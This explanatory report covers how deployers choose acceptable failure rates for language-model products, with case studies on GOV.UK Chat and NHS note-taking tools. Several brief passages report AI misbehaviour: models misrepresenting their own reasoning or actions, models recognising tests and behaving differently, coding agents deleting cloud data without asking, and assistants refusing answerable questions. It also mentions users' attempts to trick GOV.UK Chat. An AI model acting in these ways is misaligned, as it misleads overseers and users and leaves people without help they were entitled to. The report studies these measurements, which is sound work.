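# How deployers decide an acceptable residual failure rate for language model products

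## What a residual failure rate is and how one is calculated

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to produce more text. Companies build these models into products that answer customers' questions, write up medical consultations or sort documents. A product's residual failure rate is the share of uses in which it still fails after all safeguards are in place. The safeguards are everything around the model, from the documents it can consult to the people who check its work. An organisation that wants to use such a product has to decide how high a residual failure rate it can accept. Its threshold is the failure rate or score at which it releases, restricts or withdraws the product.

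Several parties have a stake in that decision. The model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, makes the underlying language model. A vendor builds a product on a model and sells it. The deployer puts the product to use with its own staff, customers or citizens, and the user types the question or reads the answer. One firm can hold several of these roles, as when a bank builds an assistant for its own customers directly on a provider's model. The person harmed may hold none of them. When a doctor uses a note-taking tool, for example, the doctor is the user, but a wrong dose in the notes can harm the patient.

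### Why the rate stays above zero

Some failures remain because of how models learn. A model that writes only true statements must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this connection to prove that a model's error rate after pretraining is at least roughly twice its error rate at judging whether an output is valid, less some correction terms. Facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, are hard for the model to infer from other examples. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

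Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the benchmarks on which developers compete give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than an admission. Web search helps, but the incentive to guess remains when the search finds nothing useful. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong, so Kalai and colleagues do not consider error unavoidable in principle, but nobody would pay for such a model.

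The product around the model adds its own failures. OpenAI's developer guide *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* describes how a product can fetch the wrong document for the model to read, or fetch the right one and still get a wrong answer. The guide treats 99.999% accuracy as unlikely with off-the-shelf methods. Failures also depend partly on chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) repeated identical prompts many times on several models and found that models with similar scores on an ordinary single-attempt test could have substantially different failure rates under repetition.

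### What to count, and out of how many

A failure rate is a fraction. It is meaningful only after someone has decided what counts as a failure, what to divide the number of failures by (the denominator), and which severity class the failures belong to, based on the harm they could do.

In a hypothetical example, an online furniture shop's support assistant gives 50,000 answers in one month, across 10,000 conversations with 8,000 customers. Reviewers read every answer and find 500 wrong ones. These occur in only 400 conversations, because an assistant that misstates the returns policy tends to misstate it again when the customer asks a follow-up question. Most of the affected customers notice the mistake or lose nothing by it, but 40 miss a refund deadline and lose money.

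| What the shop counts | Failures | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 50,000 answers | 1% |
| Conversations with a wrong answer | 400 | 10,000 conversations | 4% |
| Customers who lost money | 40 | 8,000 customers | 0.5% |

The shop could truthfully report that 99% of answers were correct or that 4% of conversations contained a mistake. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how the errors cluster. If the wrong answers had fallen at random across conversations of five answers each, 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of the conversations would have contained at least one.

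Suppose the assistant also replied "I can't help with that" to 1,500 questions that the shop's help pages answer. If the shop counts those replies as failures, the rate per answer rises from 1% to 4%. A stricter filter would turn some wrong answers into refusals, which would lower the wrong-answer rate but raise the refusal rate. AWS advises developers facing such conflicts to write down the thresholds they choose and their reasons, in *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*.

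Published failure rates also depend on whether claims or responses are counted. In a 2025 OpenAI chart of ChatGPT answers written with web browsing on, 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, while 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the newer gpt-5-thinking, the two figures were nearly the same, at 4.5% and 4.8%. The choice also changes how large an improvement looks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but that its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error, which is the relevant figure for someone who acts on the whole of a long answer.

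Severity classes keep a typing slip from counting as much as a deleted database. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests at release, grades the misbehaviour of coding agents from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The same document uses a very different denominator, conversation turns, to forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 would break the company's harassment policy.

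A definition of failure can also include how the product reached its answer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent reads a patient's record and decides, for instance, whether the patient suffered a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The evaluation checks the verdict, whether the agent found the necessary evidence, and whether it applied the right time window. The researchers then measure the reliability of the agent and its human reviewers together, which gives the residual failure rate. Two models scored almost the same on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. To bring the combined system to 76%, humans had to review 39.2% of the first model's cases and 29.6% of the second's. The 76% was a target for the experiment, and a hospital would presumably want more. A deployer who knew only the models' own error rates would have had no reason to expect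 that difference in staffing.

### The break-even rate

With the counting settled, the simplest way to choose a threshold is to ask when the product stops paying for itself. Let a correct output save S and a wrong one cost C, both relative to doing the work without the product. At a failure rate f, the average gain per output is

(1 − f) × S − f × C

and this is positive as long as

f < S / (S + C).

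OpenAI's *Model selection*, another guide for developers, applies the idea to a classifier that looks for fake news. A correct classification saves $50 of human review, and a wrong one costs $300 in extra reviews and complaints. The break-even failure rate is 50/350, or about 14.3%, so the classifier needs an accuracy of about 85.71%. OpenAI gives 85.8% without explaining the figure. It may have rounded up to one decimal place because the classifier would lose an average of five cents per article at 85.7%.

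The guide recommends aiming for 90% or more. By the same arithmetic, 90% earns $15 per article. In the guide's experiment, an older model with a basic prompt reached 84.5% and would have lost $4.25 per article. Two improved versions each reached 91.5% and would have gained $20.25 per article. Running the model cost at most little more than a cent per article, so errors account for most of the cost in this example.

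Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring scheme that leads to the same rule. They would tell a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and give it one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Setting S = 1 and C = t/(1 − t) in the formula gives a break-even failure rate of 1 − t. For the news classifier, where an error costs six times what a success saves, t is 6/7, the same 85.71%.

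The two differ in practice, however, because their rule applies to each answer, while the break-even rate applies to the average. A classifier that is 90% accurate overall may be only 60% accurate on satire, where it would lose an average of $90 per article. The deployer does better by sending satire to a person, if the product can recognise it.

Both versions leave out the cost of running and checking the product. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* includes employee time, human review, retries and rework in the cost of each successful task. If every output, right or wrong, costs R to produce and check, the break-even rate falls to (S − R)/(S + C). With $10 of checking per article, the news classifier breaks even at a failure rate of 11.4%.

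### What the formula misses

Rare, large losses can sharply lower the break-even failure rate. OpenAI's accuracy guide gives a help-desk example in which a resolved case saves $20 and a needless transfer to a human costs $40. In 5% of failures, the customer leaves the company, which costs $1,000. The average failure therefore costs 0.95 × $40 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $88, and the break-even failure rate is 20/108, or 18.5%, which matches OpenAI's figure of 81.5% accuracy. Without the lost customers, it would be 33%. At break-even, lost customers make up fewer than 1% of cases but more than half of the cost of failure.

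The result therefore depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure. A pilot of 1,000 cases at that failure rate would produce about nine lost customers. With so few, the true share of failures that lose a customer could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%, and the break-even rate anywhere from 14% to 25%. An average also doesn't reflect the risk of ruin, since a company that can absorb nine losses of $1,000 may not survive one of $10 million. Chatrath and colleagues allow for a limit on the worst outcomes in addition to the limit on the failure rate, such as a limit on the average loss across the worst few percent of cases. OpenAI reports that where a failure would be very expensive, as with a wrongly resolved fraud case, a human stayed in charge and the AI only assisted.

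*Harm to third parties.* C is what a failure costs the deployer. If a wrong answer causes a customer of the furniture shop to miss a refund deadline, the customer loses $400 and the shop keeps it, so the error may even look like a gain on the shop's books. The formula therefore permits a higher failure rate as more of the harm falls on other people, which is the reverse of what most people would want from a safety threshold. Courts, regulators and contracts can shift some of that loss back to the deployer, which raises C.

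The same average failure rate can be harder to handle when failures arrive together. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant mishandles 1% of conversations at random. In a month of 10,000 conversations, it will fail about 100 times, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. Now suppose instead that the assistant makes no mistakes for nine months, and in the tenth a faulty returns page in its document store spoils 1,000 conversations. The average is still 1%, but a support team that can fix 100 mistakes a month can't handle 1,000 at once. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) offers some evidence that failures cluster. In its experiments on variations of school mathematics problems, the errors of three small models followed systematic patterns instead of being spread evenly. A provider's update to one model can also affect every product built on it in the same week, which is a problem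 for any insurer that prices its policies from test results.

### How many tests a low rate needs

Suppose a product passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/n.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. Drug-safety staff use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts it to samples larger than 30 and warns that zero observed events do not show a treatment to be harmless. The numerator is larger for higher confidence levels, about 4.6 at 99%.

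If 300 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. With 3,000 trials and no failures, it could be as high as 0.1%. The health-software company Pieces Technologies advertised a rate of less than one severe error in 100,000 for its product. To support that rate, a tester would need about 300,000 outputs without a severe error. One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

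Modest targets are also hard to verify with a small test. OpenAI's model-selection guide gives the example of a 90% accuracy target and a test set of 100 customer interactions. If the product gets 90 of them right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. A deployer with the news classifier's costs could not tell from that result whether the product makes or loses money.

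Broadwater treats repeated answers as independent trials for convenience, but cautions that if they are correlated, the error margins will be too narrow. Asking one question 300 times shows how reliable the product is on that question. If failures depend on the topic, 300 rewordings of ten questions may provide little more information than ten independent trials. But clustering can also help the tester. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* presents a method that uses patterns in a model's failures to estimate very low failure rates from fewer samples than uniform testing would need.

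### Why test results differ from live traffic

The calculated rate applies to the questions in the test. It can differ greatly from the rate on the questions people will actually ask, which is the rate a deployer wants. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive, meaning its answer misrepresented its own reasoning or actions. The rate was 1.6% in live traffic and 5.4% on prompts similar to those that had previously led to deception. It was 88.8% in a test that asked about an image, supplied no image and imposed strict rules on the format of the answer. OpenAI attributed part of that last result to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which did not let the model say that the image was missing.

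The ranking of the models also depended on the test. The older model, GPT-5.1, had a deception rate of 34.3% on the missing-image questions and 7.7% in live traffic. A buyer who relied on the image test would have picked GPT-5.1, which deceived live users nearly five times as often as the newer model.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) identifies several causes of the gap between a model's test results and its behavior in real use. Test writers cannot think of everything users will do, and they tend to choose hard cases or repeat problems they already know. Models also notice when they are being tested and may behave differently. GPT-5.2 labelled almost 100% of the items in some traditional test sets as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

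To forecast how often a new model will misbehave in a given way after release, OpenAI takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For behaviours whose live rate changed by at least that factor, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of challenging prompts. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and the most serious failures may be rarer than that. The method also needs past conversations, which a deployer launching its first assistant does not have.

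The failure rate also depends on the model's settings. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a disclaimer from OpenAI's announcement that each score was the highest at any level of effort, meaning the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. A deployer who chooses a lower level to save money should not expect the same failure rate. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI itself cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The best estimate of a live rate therefore comes from checking a random sample of live outputs, which the deployer can do only after releasing the product to at least some users.

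### Terms for evidence, promises and insurance

A deployer that has to justify its threshold to a regulator or its own board may write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case often draws on a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could cause harm, with a risk rating and controls for each.

Contracts divide the losses between the parties. A warranty is a promise that a product will have a stated quality or performance. The furniture shop's vendor might warrant that no more than 2% of conversations will contain a wrong answer, but the promise is worth little unless the contract also specifies who reviews the conversations and what counts as wrong. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses from a defined kind of claim, such as a copyright suit over something the model wrote. A liability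 cap limits what one party can recover from the other, for example to one year's fees.

Insurance can cover some of the remaining risk. A policy's trigger is the event that must occur before the insurer pays, such as a customer's lawsuit or a measured failure rate above an agreed figure. Affirmative cover explicitly lists AI failures as insured events. Silent cover neither lists nor excludes them, so the deployer may learn only after a loss whether its policy applies.

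## GOV.UK Chat: releasing a government assistant at 90% measured accuracy

GOV.UK Chat is an assistant in the British government's mobile app that answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services, using the guidance on the government's website, GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs that website, built the assistant on Anthropic's Claude and deploys it. GDS opened it to all users of the app in spring 2026, when, by its own measure, 90% of answers were accurate. GDS published that figure but does not appear to have published a threshold that the assistant had to reach before release.

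### From prototype to launch

The first prototype, built in July 2023, ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Later that year GDS invited 1,000 people to try it, and nearly 70% of the 157 who answered a survey found its responses useful. GDS nevertheless concluded in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK, but it gave no figure. Ten months later a minister, Lord Vallance, put the prototype's accuracy at 80% in a written answer that Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces.

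GDS also noticed that some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. People are less likely to check an answer from a source they trust, so a government has a reason to set a stricter threshold than a shop would.

Two public pilots followed, the first on the website and the second in the app. In December 2025, *GOV.UK has entered the chat* announced that GDS would release the assistant based on these pilots. Three months later, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reported that accuracy had risen from 76%, which GDS described as its earliest benchmark, to 90% across all topics. Ten days after that, GDS switched the assistant on for app users without telling the press and watched the results for seven weeks before the official launch on 14 May.

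| Stage | Users | Questions | Accuracy made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | not published | 80% |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | none for this pilot |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | 90% reported in March 2026, sample not stated |
| Soft launch, 26 March to 14 May 2026 | over 7,800 | over 15,000 | "same level" as the recent pilot |

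### What counts as an accurate answer

The model first classifies each message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK guidance can answer. For questions about guidance, the system searches roughly 100,000 pages for passages with a similar meaning, and the model writes an answer from them. A further automated check screens the answer before the user sees it, along with links to the pages.

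In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS lists six criteria for judging the result:

- groundedness: the answer sticks to the GOV.UK passages that the search found
- relevance and answer rate: the answer addresses the question, and the assistant handles out-of-scope questions correctly
- factual accuracy: every fact agrees with GOV.UK
- factual completeness: the answer includes all necessary details
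- reliability: performance and answers are consistent
- reputational safety: the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content is low

Each change to the system had to improve at least one of these without making another worse, or at least that was the aim.

The published accuracy score measures more than factual accuracy. GDS's assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of content published on GOV.UK, so an answer that gives only three of a benefit's four conditions fails, as does one that invents a benefit. GDS reports that the inaccurate answers often dealt with some parts of a question and missed others, so the 10% were not all fabrications. Omissions can still be serious, because a missing condition may decide whether a family gets the money. GDS has not published how many of the inaccurate answers were incomplete and how many were false, or classified them by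 severity.

The rule also fits poorly with a deliberate design choice. When GOV.UK has no complete answer, the assistant gives a partial one and directs the user to the nearest guidance, because GDS prefers that to a misleading answer. An assistant that gave no answer in those cases might score higher on accuracy but be less useful.

Early versions declined to answer fairly often. In *Testing testing GOV.UK's AI-powered chat*, a tax publisher describes asking a trial version twice whether a company director's shares counted as employment-related. Both times it said it could not answer and asked for clarification. The publisher was impressed that it had not made anything up but did not find it very helpful. GDS saw similar cases in the web pilot and enabled the assistant to ask clarifying questions when a request was ambiguous. The assistant now answers 88% of in-scope questions.

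If the 90% covers only questions that received an answer, about 79% of in-scope questions (90% of the 88% answered) get a fully accurate answer, 9% get an inaccurate one and 12% get none.

GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, partly because the newest models were more capable but slower. Users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers, but GDS kept the delay because it ranked accuracy first. Users could start reading sooner if GDS displayed the start of an answer while the model was still writing the rest. GDS would then have to redesign some of its safety checks, presumably because a check on the finished answer would run after users had already seen part of it.

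### How far the 90% can be trusted

GDS reports reviewing the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot. If 90% of 1,338 answers were accurate, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,338), or 0.82 percentage points, giving a 95% interval from 88.4% to 91.6%. If only 88% of those questions received an answer, the sample would shrink to about 1,177 and the interval would barely widen. The accuracy of answers to the same person may be correlated, but even 641 independent answers, one for each participant, would give a margin of error of only 2.3 points either way.

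However, GDS never states that the 90% comes from those 1,338 questions. It calls the figure its latest and says its scores come from a mixture of subject experts and automated tools. Those tools include language models that grade answers, and GDS also keeps test sets of questions with ideal answers. The 90% could come from the pilot review, a test set or both. This uncertainty matters more than the sampling error, because test-set scores can differ greatly from live ones and the grading models make mistakes.

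The starting accuracy is also unclear. Vallance gave 80% for the 2023 prototype, but GDS calls 76% its earliest benchmark. GDS may have measured an even earlier version, or rescored the old answers under a stricter rule. The trial version that the tax publisher used covered only business and trade, whereas the app covers all of government. Accuracy very probably rose, since both the model and the search improved a good deal, but the 14-point rise from 76% to 90% may not be a like-for-like comparison.

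### Was there a threshold?

GDS recommends defining clear success criteria and measuring every change against them, but it does not give a number for any of its six criteria. *GOV.UK Chat*, the official transparency record from GDS's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the evaluation methods in some detail but does not give these numbers either. The public notes to GDS's testing software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, explain how to compare actual answers with expected ones but set no pass mark.

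Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a parliamentary question about the assistant's accuracy, which Baroness Lloyd answered for the government on 9 March 2026. She cited user testing and independent evaluation but gave no figure. GDS published the 90% figure a week later, three months after committing to a release.

An internal threshold may well exist. According to the transparency record, GDS produced performance estimates for internal use, and somebody must have decided that they were good enough. People outside government can only infer that 80% was too low in early 2024 and that 90% was sufficient two years later. They cannot tell whether 85% would have stopped the launch, or what live failure rate would now lead GDS to withdraw the assistant. GDS does monitor live answers and sends suspected problems to human reviewers.

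### The grounds GDS gave

GDS gave several reasons for confidence rather than a threshold. One was that people liked the assistant. In a follow-up survey, 73% of app users found it useful and 64% were satisfied. These figures are rough, because they match 33 and 29 of the 45 responses that GDS analysed. They are also close to the 2023 prototype's results of nearly 70% and just under 65%. If accuracy did rise from 80% to 90% in between, users hardly noticed, and their satisfaction is poor evidence that the answers are right.

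Users also made 508 attempts during the pilots to trick the assistant into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and GDS reports that all of them failed. By the rule of three, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as 0.6%.

*Warnings and links.* New users see a screen reminding them that AI can make mistakes, and every answer links to its sources. The terms of use, *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), make users responsible for checking the answers. They also describe the answers as unreliable "in some exceptional cases", which seems too weak for a measured error rate of one in ten, even allowing for the strict scoring. The trial version on the web told people never to act on an answer without checking GOV.UK. Checking every answer loses much of the time saved, and the prototype's users had already shown that some people don't do it. In a case about an airline's chatbot, a Canadian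 tribunal considered whether such a disclaimer legally protects the deployer.

GDS reported that its assistant scored higher on government questions than widely used consumer products, but named neither the products nor their scores. The comparison is relevant because people will ask ChatGPT about their benefits whether or not the government offers an alternative. Tests by the Open Data Institute offer some indirect support for GDS's claim. It put more than 22,000 synthetic questions to general-purpose models and compared the replies with GOV.UK. Most replies were accurate, but every model produced a long tail of very bad ones. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order.

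The institute found that models do not reliably put official sources first unless a developer configures them to, as GDS has done. Its benchmark did not include GOV.UK Chat, so the results cannot confirm GDS's claim. The institute also found that general models became less accurate when made to answer more briefly. GDS wants short answers for a phone screen, so it would be worth testing whether brevity also makes its assistant less accurate, even though the assistant works from retrieved pages.

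Ian Murray, then minister for digital government, told The Times that the assistant was "much more accurate than the human context". *The model is not the service* (2026), an essay by the firm Bearing & Course Advisory, quotes this remark and disputes the comparison. Neither Murray nor GDS seems to have published an error rate for helpline staff.

It is sensible to compare the assistant's error rate with that of human advisers. If advisers got 15% of questions wrong, an assistant that got 10% wrong would leave the public better informed, and withholding it until it was perfect would do harm. To make the comparison, GDS would need to put the same questions to helpline staff and score their answers under the same rule. Staff would probably score badly, since few people recite every condition on a page of guidance over the telephone.

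But an adviser can also ask about the caller's circumstances, look up a record or pass the case to a specialist, so the essay argues that the fair comparison is between whole services. Some people in GDS's pilots wanted that kind of help. A fault in the assistant's search can also mislead everyone who asks, like the furniture shop's faulty returns page, whereas a misinformed adviser misleads only their own callers.

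### Outside tests on tax

The first public criticism came within days of the launch, when Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer, told The Times that the assistant gave misleading answers, including on childcare and capital gains tax (Horton, 2026, *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*). One question concerned a person on £99,000 a year who was about to earn £1,000 more. The assistant reportedly replied that they would keep their tax-free childcare because no upper income limit affected them at that level. The limit applies to expected adjusted net income above £100,000, so the conclusion could be correct, since the extra £1,000 would take them to the limit but not over it. The department told National Technology News that the answers were appropriate (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). Under GDS's scoring rule, an answer that leaves out the threshold would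 seem to fail.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, ran its own trial of the assistant in May 2026 and described three of the answers in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The assistant correctly and thoroughly answered a question about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. When asked about giving a house to a sister, it said that no capital gains tax would arise, but the law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver can owe tax without receiving any money.

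In the third question, someone with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment. The answer began with an unqualified "No", which is correct only if their total taxable income is £35,000 or less. The advice to check came further down, where a hurried reader could miss it.

LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax was below 90%, but it gave no figures and acknowledged that its sample was small. If it had asked 20 questions and found 15 answers correct, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%, which would not rule out GDS's 90%. Both findings could also be right, because GDS's figure is an average across topics. If a third of all questions were about tax and the assistant got 80% of them right, 95% accuracy on everything else would still give an average of 90%. Tax is among the subjects people ask about most, but GDS has not published accuracy by topic.

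According to the break-even formula, a 10% failure rate still leaves users better off on average if the harm from a failure is less than nine times the benefit of a good answer. Whether this holds depends on the topic. It easily holds for a question about how to renew a driving licence, but almost certainly not for someone about to give away a house.

### Since the launch

*AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the launch, though users have to opt in to the assistant. In *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), GDS reported that performance during the soft launch matched the recent pilot, but did not say how many live answers it had checked.

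The government hopes for much heavier use. Its press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, mentions call centres that take around 100,000 calls a day and research suggesting the assistant could answer up to half of callers' questions. If 50,000 callers a day each got one answer from it instead, about 5,000 answers a day would fail GDS's accuracy test. The government plans to keep helplines open for those who need them. However, in *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), the accountants' body ICAEW found it unclear whether the government sees the assistant as an addition to helplines or a replacement.

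*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, which GDS published in August 2026, still calls the assistant experimental and refers to a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy", but it gives no new accuracy figure. GDS built the system so that it can move to newer Claude models, and after each change the 90% figure describes a version that the public no longer uses.

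## Safety cases: NHS note-taking tools and OpenAI's release reviews

The Government Digital Service gave the public several reasons to trust GOV.UK Chat, but no argument connecting them to its decision to release it. An English hospital must set out such an argument in a safety case before it uses software to write up consultations. OpenAI began to adopt safety cases for its own models in the autumn of 2026.

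### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about one product in one setting. An NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals or other health services, might claim that a note-taking tool is acceptably safe for its outpatient clinics. Nobody can test a claim that broad directly, so the trust breaks it into smaller ones: staff have identified the ways the tool could hurt a patient, each hazard has a control that makes its risk acceptable, and someone would notice if a control stopped working. Evidence such as test results, training records and audits of finished notes supports the smallest claims. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to each claim.

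Suppose the vendor tests 500 draft notes and finds that 20 of them contain a drug allergy the patient doesn't have. This is evidence about drafts, but the trust's safety case has to cover medical records. The trust therefore has to argue that clinicians read every draft and delete most of the invented allergies. If nobody has measured how many they delete, the safety case lacks evidence for that step.

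### Two standards for one tool

Note-taking tools, which health staff call ambient scribes, record a consultation, transcribe it and use a language model to draft the clinical note. In England the manufacturer must follow the safety standard DCB0129, and the organisation that deploys the tool must follow a companion standard, DCB0160. Each must identify hazards, reduce the risks to an acceptable level and document the result. The deployer's assessment covers matters the manufacturer can't know, such as how drafts get into the local record system and how much time doctors there have between patients.

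NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells trusts to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and obtain the manufacturer's own safety case. It also suggests asking the supplier how often the product makes errors and omissions, and whether clinicians have validated those rates. The standards still apply during pilots, which may last up to four months. NHS England runs a register of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. For contracts, the guidance gives 99.9% as an example availability target, but it gives no comparable figure for the accuracy of the notes and leaves that measure to the trust.

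Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) sets out how the trust manages clinical risk in all its health software. Staff from several disciplines meet to work through "what if" questions about a product, then record and rate the hazards. The clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, reviews the safety case and recommends whether to go live. Two senior executives are accountable for the risk. The trust doesn't give the safety officer delivery targets that might conflict with objective advice.

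Other deployers are less well prepared. *The NHS's digital blind spot*, by Grimes and Oskrochi, describes clinicians who did not know their legal duties, suppliers who appeared to treat safety documents as an afterthought, and GP practices that have to do safety work without a hospital's specialist departments. Grimes and Oskrochi both sell compliance services, so they have a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but SSLMCs, a group of committees representing GPs, has made a similar complaint that it is unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own safety officer. NHS England is reviewing both standards, and its DCB0129 page, *Clinical Risk Management*, invited comments until 11 September 2026.

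### How a hazard gets its score

The trust rates the severity and likelihood of each hazard in the log on five-level scales, and a matrix converts the two ratings into a score from 1 to 5.

| Severity | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
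| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The safety case for the NHS's *111 Referral Standard* gives the definitions behind the levels. Severity depends on both the injury and the number of patients. One death is major, and several deaths are catastrophic. A severe injury to one patient who should recover soon is considerable. The scores then have these consequences:

- 1: acceptable, with no further action
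- 2: acceptable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it gained, or would be impractical
- 3: undesirable, and acceptable only if further reduction is impractical
- 4: someone must eliminate the hazard or add controls
- 5: unacceptable

Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys rates residual risk in words instead of numbers. It accepts low and moderate risks. For a significant risk, it requires evidence that staff have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In exceptional cases, it can accept a high or very high risk if the clinical benefits justify it. If these five labels correspond to the five scores, the trust's policy is more permissive than the national wording, under which a score of 5 is unacceptable.

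The definitions of likelihood contain no numbers. "Medium" means "possible", and "low" describes something that could happen but usually will not, which could fit a rate of 10% or 0.1%. *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs* (2024), by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, sets very low at 1% of notes, low at 10%, medium between 10% and 60%, high at 60% and very high at 90%. The researchers worked at Tortus, a London company that makes one of these tools.

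### An invented allergy, before and after review

The 500 test notes included an invented allergy. The patient said that penicillin had never caused any trouble, but the draft recorded a penicillin allergy. A year later, a hospital doctor treating the patient for a serious infection could rely on that record and choose a less effective drug. The patient could die, so the trust rates the severity as major.

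The error appeared in 20 of 500 drafts, or 4%. If "very low" likelihood means up to 1% and "low" means above 1% and up to 10%, the likelihood is low and the score is 3. Sampling error is unlikely to change the score, because the true rate is probably between 2.5% and 6%, which is still low.

The trust then adds clinician review as a control. If clinicians catch 90% of the invented allergies, 0.4% of notes still contain one, so the likelihood drops to very low and the score becomes 2. If they catch only 60%, 1.6% of notes still contain one and the score stays at 3. The rating therefore depends on whether clinicians catch more than three-quarters of these errors. That cut-off is uncertain, because Asgari and colleagues also express their lowest level as 0.5 in 25 examples, or 2%, and under that limit catching half of the errors would be enough to bring the score down to 2.

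A score of 2 can also cover a lot of errors. In a trust with 200,000 consultations a year, an error rate of 0.4% would add 800 false allergies to the records. A rate just under 1% would add nearly 2,000 and get the same score. Patient Safety Learning describes how a false detail can spread from a record into referral letters, discharge summaries and later notes, so correcting the original may not be enough.

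Better review cannot bring the score down to 1, because a major hazard scores 2 even when its likelihood is very low. So the trust must show that reducing the risk further would be impractical or not worth the cost. That could be hard if the vendor can stop the tool from writing to the allergy list and make the doctor enter allergies by hand.

The rules also allow other scores for the same hazard. If the trust considered a severe but temporary injury more realistic than a death, it would rate the severity as considerable, and the score would be 2 both before and after clinician review. The score would also be 2 both times if the trust kept the severity at major but estimated how often a patient would die, which is far rarer than the error itself. In both cases the score would stay the same even though review prevents most of the errors.

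Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports that organisations interpret "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", two headings in NHS England's hazard log template, in very different ways. A trust that treats clinician review as an existing control may include its effect in the initial score. If it then lists review again as a new control, it counts the benefit twice. A buyer comparing two hazard logs would need to know the assumptions behind each initial score.

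### What clinicians found in generated notes

Asgari and colleagues also tried to measure how often such errors occur. They took transcripts of 25 mock primary-care consultations from a public collection and had GPT-4 write 450 notes from them, using 18 configurations that differed mostly in the instructions given to the model. At least two doctors, paid £5 a note, checked each note against its transcript, and senior clinicians at Tortus settled the final labels.

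The doctors looked for hallucinations (statements the transcript did not support) and omissions (relevant details missing from the note). They called an error major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate per sentence | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | about 84 | 286 |
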